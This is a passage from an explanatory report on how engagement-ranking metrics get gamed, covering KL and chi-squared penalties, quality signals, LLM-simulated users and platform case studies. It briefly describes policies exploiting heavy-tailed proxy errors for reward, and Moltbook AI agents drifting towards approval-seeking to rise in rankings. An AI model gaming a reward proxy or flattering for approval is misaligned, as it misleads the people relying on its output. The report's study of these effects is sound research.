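The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the trusted one's:

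KL(π, π₀) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

If the trusted ranker gives quarrelsome posts 10% of its recommendations, raising their share to 20% adds a divergence of 0.04, while raising it to 90% adds 1.76. Because this divergence is deducted as a penalty, a program needs a large gain in engagement to justify a large change. Coppolillo and colleagues used a penalty of this general kind when they trained a model to write posts that spread.

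The penalty requires no detector, so it can restrain tricks that nobody has thought of. It can still fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases, so the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can then gain arbitrarily high proxy reward, at almost no KL penalty, without being any more useful than the trusted policy.

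In a simplified example, the trusted ranker has probability 1/M³ of picking an item that the metric overrates by M points. A new ranker picks such items with probability 10/M and otherwise behaves the same way. Its average score on the metric rises by about 10 points, whatever M is, but users gain nothing if the metric's errors are unrelated to quality. The third column of the table repeats the calculation for a light tail, where the trusted ranker's probability is e^(−M).

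| Size of error, M | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the ranker can gain its 10 points for almost no penalty by looking for rarer and larger errors, and raising κ does not help because it can always look for a larger one. If the tail is light, extreme errors are so improbable under the trusted policy that choosing them still incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty leads to policies that are as useful as one likes.

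They tested reward models, the programs that score answers when developers train language models, and found results consistent with light tails. That is reassuring for language models trained on such scores, but engagement may behave differently. View counts have a very long tail, as a few items get an enormous share of views. The relevant tail, however, is that of the gap between engagement and quality, which a platform could estimate only with an independent measure of quality.

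Later work changes how the penalty measures distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy begins to favour something the trusted policy almost never did:

χ² = Σₓ (π(x) − π₀(x))² / π₀(x)

A standard inequality then limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the metric:

rise in average error ≤ √(χ² × variance of the error under π₀)

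In the last column of the table, larger errors carry a larger penalty, which closes the loophole. The limit applies only if the variance is finite, which it is not for the heaviest tails.

Both versions preserve whatever is wrong with the trusted policy. If last year's ranker already favoured clickbait, a penalty for change makes that bias harder to remove. Neither version restrains creators. If a ranker kept recommending the same channels at the same rates while those channels replaced careful repair guides with alarmingly titled content, a divergence that compared only how often the ranker showed each channel would remain at zero.

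## Adding quality signals to the ranking objective

A penalty lowers the score of content that uses tricks. A platform can also raise the score of content that benefits users, but it needs to know what benefits them, and their behaviour can be a misleading guide to that.

### Two selves and one watch time

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

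Each user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability m that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item and still wants more afterwards with probability s. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The time an item takes would always have been worth 1 elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call m the content's moreishness and s its span. On average,

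session length = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − m/(1 − m)

The first term in each formula covers items the user wanted on reflection, and the second covers items the user consumed only on impulse. Impulsive consumption makes the session longer but reduces the benefit.

The formulas can be applied to single videos by treating each minute as an item. With v = 1.5, two videos might compare as follows:

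| Video | Span, s | Moreishness, m | Minutes watched | Minutes wanted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake repair | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Prank compilation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

A ranker that scores by watch time gives these two kinds of video the same score. Users in this model don't open videos when they expect a net loss, so they would never open the second kind if they recognised it in advance. But users who can't tell the two apart, and see both equally often, gain 0.25 per video on average and keep opening both.

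Suppose the platform changes its repair videos and average watch time rises from 5 to 7.5 minutes. If the cause is greater span (s = 0.87), the net benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.75. If the cause is greater moreishness (m = 0.71), the net benefit falls to zero. The watch-time log is the same in both cases. Any further rise in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

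Removing everything moreish would be a mistake if such content is also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.3 as m goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then peaks at 3.5, when m is 0.5 and a session lasts 6 minutes. Engagement peaks at about 11 minutes, when the net benefit is zero.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so changing that goal would not help. The platform needs information besides their behaviour.

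### Asking users

Much of what people outside the platforms know about using quality signals in ranking comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper combines public evidence with a day of discussion among 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute.

A platform can survey a small sample of viewers about a particular item. The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" after they have watched seven seconds or half of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those viewers respond. That gives fewer than 100 answers per million views, whereas every view has a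 watch time.

Survey answers are too few to have much effect on a ranker trained on all the data at once, so Li and colleagues at Kuaishou trained a separate part of the model on the answers alone. They also trained the main ranker to place videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. In a seven-day test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about 0.5% in each, and a retention measure by 0.04%. The survey leaves out viewers who swipe away within seconds, and these may include the viewers most annoyed by a misleading title.

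The choice of question matters too. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more like it. When answers to the third question were added to a model that predicted next-day return, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. Answers to the other two made no significant difference. The researchers, who work at Meta, then used predicted answers to the third question to move videos up or down the ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026) and reported content fell by 1.4%.

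However, people can expect to return to something they would rather give up. Asking whether something was "worth your time" seems closer to asking what they think of it on reflection, so a platform that chooses its question by how well the answers predict return visits may reject the more useful question.

Survey answers are rare, so platforms rank by predicted answers. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Creators can't easily flood a random survey the way they can flood a comment section, but they could learn which features the prediction model scores highly and copy those.

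Surveys about users' lives or the platform as a whole are even harder to use. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

### Scoring the content

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or a fixed rule. A classifier can score every item as soon as it is uploaded, but at that point it can use only the pixels and the caption, as Instagram Engineering explains. Instagram therefore began work on a model that also uses comments and other engagement. This gives the model more evidence, but it also lets creators influence their quality scores with the same tricks that raise engagement. Creators can also copy the surface features of good work, as the rewriting program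 did in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

Approval from people who usually disagree may be harder to fake. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments tended to be better when a politically diverse audience engaged with them. A group with enough accounts on each side could still fake this agreement.

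### Letting users adjust the feed

User controls, such as blocking an account, muting a word or choosing "see less like this", let people express what they want to see in future, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults make a large difference. According to a document quoted in a court case against Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch this on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

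Even rare signals can be useful. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from actions such as clicking the X on a post. Using its predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" survey results by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But people also report or block posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms limit the influence of these signals or give users trust scores.

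### Rewarding return visits

Ranking for retention avoids having to interpret each click, but retention is slow to measure and hard to attribute to particular items. A user who returns on Thursday may have liked one of the 80 videos they saw on Tuesday, or may have received a notification. Pinterest uses a narrower measure. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that links each saved image to later visits to it. In an online test, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

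A typical test can end long before the full effect of a ranking change on retention appears. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that early results are biased while the mix of users is still adjusting. Suppose a platform gains 100 users and loses 5% of its users each week, so it settles at 2,000 users. A new ranking raises viewing per user by 5% but also raises the weekly loss to 5.5%. Total viewing is 5% higher at first, but once the platform has shrunk to about 1,820 users, it is 4.5% lower than before the change.

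A creator can game retention by splitting one brake repair tutorial across three videos, and a platform can game it by sending more notifications. Retention is also a coarse measure of benefit. In the two-selves model, users return whenever they expect a net benefit above zero, so retention can't distinguish a benefit of 2.5 from one of 0.1.

Netflix uses predictions of long-term outcomes to train a ranker based on a language model. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, explain that training on raw viewing records could favour binge-watching over discovery. Separate reward models therefore estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is linked to outcomes such as returning or exploring more of the catalogue. These estimates set a weight wᵢ for each training example:

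ranking loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × loss on example i

If one play has a weight of 2 and another 0.5, an error on the first counts four times as much. Other rewards serve business aims, such as balancing films and games.

In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, Li and colleagues at Netflix compared the whole new system with the existing ranker. The new ranker raised Netflix's core metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain, but the test does not show how much the weighting contributed. Because the weights come from past behaviour, they may also reward a habit that members would rather break.

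### Improving welfare without measuring it

Clicks can mislead even when users have no inner conflict, because a click shows that an item was good enough but not how good it was. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows two items per visit, and the user takes the better one or neither. In the paper's main numerical example, popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users and −1 to everyone else, which averages zero across all users. Each item's value also varies randomly.

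If p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement always shows two popular items. Besbes and colleagues propose PEAR, a policy that starts with one popular item and one niche item. After every choice, it updates the probability that the user is a niche enthusiast, and it switches to two popular items once that probability falls below p. When p is tiny, the switch happens the first time a user doesn't choose the niche item. About 91% of non-enthusiasts reach that point on their first visit.

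The effect depends on the discount factor δ, which sets how much the platform values later visits. Compared with always showing popular items, PEAR has these effects as p approaches zero:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| User welfare | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

With most users, the platform loses some engagement to the less appealing pair for only about one visit, while enthusiasts benefit on every visit. PEAR achieves this without measuring anyone's benefit, although it requires p and the value of popular items as inputs. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy that requires neither and explores for a fixed number of visits. With δ = 0.999 and few enthusiasts, this policy also greatly increased welfare while losing very little engagement.

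The 53% gain is an average, and all of it goes to the enthusiasts. If they are one user in a thousand, each niche item must be worth 999 to them, and the other 999 users do slightly worse than before. Real tastes are unlikely to be that extreme. The conflict with engagement also depends on the taste being rare. If one user in a hundred were an enthusiast and δ were 0.99, the same model implies that PEAR would also increase engagement, so a patient engagement maximiser would have reason to explore anyway.

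### Practitioners' evidence

Tom Cunningham, who worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, claims in *Ranking by Engagement* that engagement ranking increases retention compared with chronological feeds, that the most engaging content is often poor, and that adding quality predictions can increase retention further. The workshop paper supports all three claims, but it is not an independent source because Cunningham is its lead author.

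Published experiments support part of the first claim. In 2020, switching users to a partly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures measure activity, not whether people return. The evidence on retention comes from workshop participants, who reported that retention stayed lower for months or years in their companies' own experiments. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also used signals other than engagement, so the results do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

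The Integrity Institute found that between 60% and 80% of the posts on Facebook's most-viewed lists in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks. Many participants also reported that engagement and quality were negatively correlated, especially for political and health content. By contrast, in the game of Immorlica and colleagues, items with more engagement are at least as good as those with less when users are identical.

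The correlation between quality and predicted engagement is hard to measure in a feed that ranks by both, because the feed shows a poor item only if its predicted engagement is high, while good items can appear with less. The two would therefore look negatively related among the items shown even if they were unrelated overall. Chronological feeds are not necessarily better. In the 2020 experiment, switching to one raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook, whose normal ranking already included quality signals.

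Two company experiments support the third claim. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. This group had about 0.4% more impressions after a month, but less overall activity than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases. The accounts of these experiments come from leaked documents and books and give few details of the long-term gains, and the experiments again measured activity. Participants said that many quality signals significantly increase retention itself.

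Participants also reported that some survey predictions were linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. The Kuaishou and Meta tests now provide some evidence, over periods of one and two weeks. The theory also predicts that creators would drop their tricks if a whole platform ranked by quality, but none of these experiments shows whether they would.

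### Whose idea of quality

A platform that ranks by quality may be substituting its own taste for the user's. Even the two-selves model involves such a choice, because it counts only the reflective self's benefit. The objection is weak for clickbait, because the clickbait and ad-farm signals had the largest effect in Facebook's experiment, and users whose feeds were ranked without the quality signals eventually became less active.

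It is much stronger for what Cunningham calls sensitive content, which includes nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech. Such content often increases both engagement and retention, and users often view it fairly positively when platforms ask them. Platforms still want less of it because it attracts criticism from advertisers, regulators and the press. Cunningham says they prefer to target it indirectly, through correlated signals, and to justify this by citing users' preferences.

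Survey answers can serve as a quality signal. According to the workshop paper, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

Ranking by users' stated preferences has its own problems. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* re-ranked about 20 tweets per participant by whether the participant wanted to see tweets like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side did not. The reader may be happy with that feed, but a measure of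 the reader's benefit leaves out the people under attack. Harm to others can be a good reason to demote hate speech that readers enjoy, but a low "quality" score obscures that reason.

The same experiment suggests a way to limit the platform's influence. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well and contained much less divisive content. They had only those 20 or so tweets to choose from, and they did not test how the new order would affect engagement.

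## How the simulated results compare with real platforms

Simulated results apply to real platforms only if simulated users behave like people. Rule-based users just follow the researcher's rules, so recent tests of this have concentrated on users simulated by language models. Most data from real platforms record only what users saw, so they rarely show whether quality fell because creators made worse content or because the ranker chose worse items.

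### How simulated users respond to a feed

Peng and colleagues tested whether users simulated by a language model respond to a feed in the directions that theories of attention and social influence predict. They built a copy of the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 users, whose profiles and follower links came from real accounts. A small Qwen model decided whether each user read, liked, reposted or quoted a post. Feeds held about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts. Some prompts described what people usually do, for example that about 80% of responses are likes.

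When the prompt did not describe reposting as normal, the odds of a response were 73% lower in the longest feed than in the shortest, as one would expect of people with limited attention. Posts with more earlier likes and reposts attracted many more responses. When the prompt did describe reposting as normal, part of the pattern reversed, and popular posts did better in long feeds than in short ones. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

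The size of the effect matters because users who follow the crowd too closely would let early luck outweigh quality. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared an effect size with human data in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. Their 13,835 simulated users each saw 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X. In some conditions, the researchers replaced two or four posts in each feed with verified news. An earlier field experiment had increased the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations.

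| Study | Rise in news share of feed | Rise in news share of engagement or viewing | Rise per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The match is encouraging but loose, because the human study counted videos watched and the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

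The same simulation probably also distorts the effect of a post's position in the feed. In unmodified feeds, 70% of responses went to the first three of the 40 posts. Moving the two added news posts to the top raised news engagement from 0.23 to 1.62 actions per feed. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives the whole feed at once and may favour certain positions in any long text. A simulated creator could therefore gain more than a real one from reaching the top, which would overstate the reward for gaming the feed.

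### How closely they resemble real posters

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested how well a small Llama model could reproduce what particular X users had written about politics. They compared giving the model examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it, which means training it further on X data. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

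In English, prompted replies scored 0.019 for word overlap with the real replies, while fine-tuned ones scored 0.239. In German, even the fine-tuned replies reached only 0.021. Word overlap is a strict test, since a person can express one opinion in many ways, but sentiment showed a similar gap in English, where its correlation between real and imitated replies was 0.39 with prompting and 0.59 with fine-tuning. El and Zou's simulated readers also relied on prompting, though with a larger model, so their reactions need a similar check before anyone treats them as typical of people.

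A simulated forum can resemble a real one overall even if its individual members do not resemble real users. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each lasting 30 days, with 30 separate periods from the technology section of Voat, a former forum site similar to Reddit. A classifier gave each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

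| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The simulation produced a similar number of opening posts to Voat partly because the researchers had set its activity levels from other Voat data. The toxicity scores are more informative. The simulation was only somewhat more toxic than Voat overall, but it put far too much of the toxicity in opening posts rather than replies. It also lacked Voat's small group of extremely active posters.

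These agents have no memory beyond the posts and user details in each prompt, and nothing rewards them for attracting attention. They therefore cannot learn over several weeks that angry posts bring more replies, the kind of adaptation that could lower the quality of what gets posted.

### Prompts that supply the result

A simulation may also reproduce a human pattern because researchers asked for it in the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 language-model simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, remember earlier events, receive minimal steering and not know the experiment's purpose. Researchers should also compare the results with real human data.

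At least 91.1% of the simulations broke one or more of these requirements, and only 14 met all six. Six recent language models correctly identified an experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The models also rated about half of the prompts as steering the agents too much, although these ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

The researchers repeated five of the experiments under stricter conditions. In one, about fake news, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without it, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents tended to copy the majority after reading how many others chose each answer, but did so less when they had to work out the others' views from a discussion. A pattern in how social networks grow still appeared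 under the stricter conditions, so breaking a requirement does not necessarily make a result wrong.

The audit concerns claims about human society. El and Zou's finding that training on popularity can change what a language model writes is partly about the model, and only the simulated audience stands in for people. The ranker in CHASE was a language model, as in the AI answer systems it represents, so that result depends less on realistic human users.

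### Errors that would exaggerate or hide a decline

The effects in this table are inferences from how the simulations work. No study has measured them.

| Error in the simulation | Likely effect on the simulated decline in quality |
|---|---|
| Users respond too much to the top of the feed | Exaggerates it, because tricks that win the top place pay too well |
| Users follow popularity counts too closely | Exaggerates it, because clicks carry too little information about quality |
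| Users cannot remember who misled them | Exaggerates it, because a clickbait creator keeps their trust |
| Creators cannot remember what succeeded | Hides it, because they never learn which tricks work |
| Too few creators are very active | Hides it, because heavy posters have the most reason to study the metric |
| Models are politer than people | Hides it, because they avoid provocation that would pay |
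| Opening posts are too toxic from the start | Hides it, because they have less room to get worse |

Memory appears twice because adding it to users has the opposite effect from adding it to creators. Adding it only to creators could make a simulation more pessimistic without making it more accurate.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube's change of metric in 2012 closely resembles the experiments in which a simulated platform switches its ranking rule. YouTube began to favour watch time in its suggested videos and later in its search results, and reported that people then clicked less and watched more.

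That result is about selection among existing videos. The ranker could have produced it on the first day by showing misleadingly titled videos less often. Creators would have taken longer to respond, and watch time gave them mixed incentives. Suppose viewers watch three minutes of a concise four-minute repair video. If the creator pads it to 12 minutes and viewers stay for five, it earns more watch time without explaining anything more.

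Independent animators complained that the change favoured creators who could record long videos quickly, such as people filming themselves playing games. An animator may need weeks to make a few minutes of video. If this account is right, the change reduced the advantage of clickbait but also put videos that take a lot of work per minute at a disadvantage.

Other changes could explain any shift in what people uploaded. YouTube opened its advertising programme to many more creators in the same year, which gave newcomers a reason to publish. Phones and faster connections were making longer videos easier to watch. To separate these causes, researchers would need a random sample of all uploads from before and after the change of metric, including videos that almost nobody saw. Raters who did not know the dates could judge their quality. If the change of metric was responsible, the shift should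 be largest among channels that relied most on YouTube's suggestions.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that people would discuss with friends and family, a target it called "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, using internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Before any adjustment for who was interacting, a post with 100 likes scored 100, while a post with 20 likes and 10 substantial comments scored 320.

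Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well under its new ranking and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output, and blamed the new ranking. Facebook's researchers concluded that parties and publishers were moving towards outrage.

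This is stronger evidence about supply than anything from YouTube, because creators said they had changed what they made and explained why. But their accounts may be biased. The new feed gave publishers less space, so they had cause to resent it, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Negativity is also an imperfect measure of low quality, since accurate criticism of a government is negative too.

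Politics may have become angrier over the same period. Comparing each publisher's Facebook posts with the articles on its website would help test this. If both became angrier at the same rate, the cause was probably outside Facebook. If the Facebook posts changed more, and changed most at publishers that depended on Facebook for readers, the ranking is more likely to be the cause. Researchers would need every post those publishers made, because a sample of popular posts would reflect both what the publishers chose to post and what the ranking promoted.

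### What Twitter's ranking selected

Smitha Milli and colleagues measured selection directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Immorlica and colleagues reused data from this audit to test their creator game. The version published in 2025 covers 806 American Twitter users, studied over two weeks in February 2023. Each participant rated, in random order, the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed.

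The ranked tweets were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents. Participants did not prefer the ranked political tweets, and they felt worse about the other side after reading them. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, but it raised all four emotions. GPT-4 labelled the tweets' content in a broadly similar way, so it is less likely that the result came from readers misjudging the tone. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

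Both feeds drew on existing tweets, so the difference between them does not show that anyone had started to write worse ones. Part of the difference may arise because the ranked feed could include tweets from accounts the user did not follow.

A later study removes that complication by looking only at posts from followed accounts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model then identified which values each post expressed. The values common among posts from followed accounts matched users' own values reasonably well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' values and those the ranking amplified was −0.15, so the ranker favoured posts that suited users less.

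Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them much less closely. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the ranker then shows them more such posts. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the study covered 961 interactions by 149 people and did not vary the ranking. A post that conflicts with someone's values may still be accurate and well written.

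The supply of posts could still have changed unnoticed, since the followed accounts had been posting under engagement ranking for years. Researchers could test this using a change in X's ranking weights if they knew the exact day it took effect. X's published weight for a reply was much lower in 2026 than in 2023. If people had learned to provoke replies, provocative posts should have become a smaller share of everything they wrote after the weight fell, including posts the ranker hardly showed. Practitioners report that ranked feeds bring users back more often, but this does not show whether the supply has changed, because users can return to a well-chosen feed while the posts it draws from get worse.

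### Payment for corrections on Weibo

Weibo lets users attach corrections, called annotations, to other people's posts, and the company reviews them before displaying them. In May 2025 it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for an approved annotation. Only the first approved annotation on a post earns money, and each account can earn from at most three a day. Weibo therefore pays users for passing a review, whereas the metrics at YouTube and Facebook rewarded audience reactions.

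*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares the 90 days after payments began with a forecast based on the earlier trend. A language model scored each annotation from 1 to 5 for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and quality is the average of the five scores.

| Measure | Before | After | Forecast without payment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
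| Active contributors per day | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +70.9% |
| Annotations per day | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% |
| Quality, 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | −0.001 |
| Displayed annotations per day | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% |
| Engagement per annotation, log scale | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 | −1.46 |

Output more than doubled relative to the forecast, with no sign of lower quality, as one would hope when a platform pays for work that passes a check. But the 90% interval for the quality gap runs from −0.24 to +0.24, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction. Some users complained about copied or low-effort annotations, which an average score might not reveal.

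Engagement was about 77% below the forecast, a gap of 1.46 on this scale. More than two thirds of that gap comes from the forecast that engagement would keep rising, and the rest from an actual fall. If the earlier rise would have levelled off anyway, the effect of the payments was much smaller.

Lower quality is only one possible reason for the fall. Based on what was visible when the researchers collected the data, about 14% of annotations were displayed before the payments and 7% afterwards. Many of the additional annotations may therefore have had no audience, and readers had to divide their attention among more of those that were displayed. Payment may also have drawn contributors to obscure posts that were easy to correct.

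Lin and colleagues had no records of how often users saw each annotation, how reviewers decided or whom Weibo paid. View counts would show whether readers had become less interested in annotations or were just seeing fewer of them. Review records would show whether Weibo was rejecting a growing share of poor work. Payment records would let researchers follow each contributor before and after the first payment, to separate changes in effort from the arrival of newcomers.

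Engagement on Weibo was a poor indicator of annotation quality. Across almost three years of data, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.07, and more than half of all annotations had no likes, comments or reposts. If Weibo had paid contributors by engagement, they would have earned almost nothing extra for careful checking.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles a public simulation of a platform, except that no researcher controls it. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, followed it for three weeks, during which heavy spam led the platform to delete tens of thousands of posts. Apart from the deletions, the figures below exclude spam, because the researchers removed what the platform had left.

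| | 27 January to 6 February | 7 to 9 February | 10 to 16 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the platform deleted | 1.1% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Comments per post, mean | 31.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Comments per post, median | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Length of a typical post, characters | 486 | 678 | 648 |
| Positive comments | 60.4% | 62.1% | 67.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that engagement on Moltbook collapsed while the quality of its content stayed steady or improved. They think the novelty wore off and the agents returned to their main work, such as coding for their owners. If so, the low engagement was not a sign of low quality.

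The median number of comments per post stayed at four through the spam crisis, so the first drop in the mean came from the most heavily discussed posts, a few of which had tens of thousands of comments. The timing of data collection may also explain some of the fall in engagement. The researchers collected their main data on 16 February, when the earliest posts had had almost three weeks to attract comments and the latest had had a few days at most.

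Some of the early comments came from bots. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in a separate sample before the platform stopped them. If they wrote the same share of the comments in the first column, the mean without them would be about 21.6, so their removal would account for less than half of the drop to 8.3. New rules may also have contributed. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, found that rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately.

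The improvement in content is also uncertain. Deleting most posts from the middle period could have raised the typical length even if no agent wrote differently. A more positive tone may even be a way to game the rankings, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agreeable content rises in Moltbook's rankings and that agents drift towards seeking approval. In *Behind the Prompt* (2026), a classifier rated 51.3% of posts from the first 12 days as low quality, but the paper has no comparable figure for later weeks, so it cannot show a trend.

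It is also not clear how much of this the agents did by themselves. Agents on Moltbook normally wake at regular intervals, so Li took irregular posting as a sign that a person had stepped in. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear. When Moltbook returned after 44 hours offline, every agent had to log in again, and agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Li takes this as support for the method.

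Timing is a rough guide, however. An agent that posted 20 times at four-hour intervals, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a variation score of about 1.5. Li counts anything above 1 as human influence, so the shutdown could have made regular agents look irregular if the calculation included that gap. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts showed no clear link with timing. Even when a person prompted an agent to post, the agent may have chosen the words.

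Comment counts taken 24 hours after each post, excluding known bot accounts, would show how far engagement really fell. Blind ratings of all posts, including deleted ones, would show whether the agents' writing changed or the platform had only removed the worst of it. Researchers would also need the agents' logs, which record when a person gave an instruction, to find out whether agents adapt to votes without human help.
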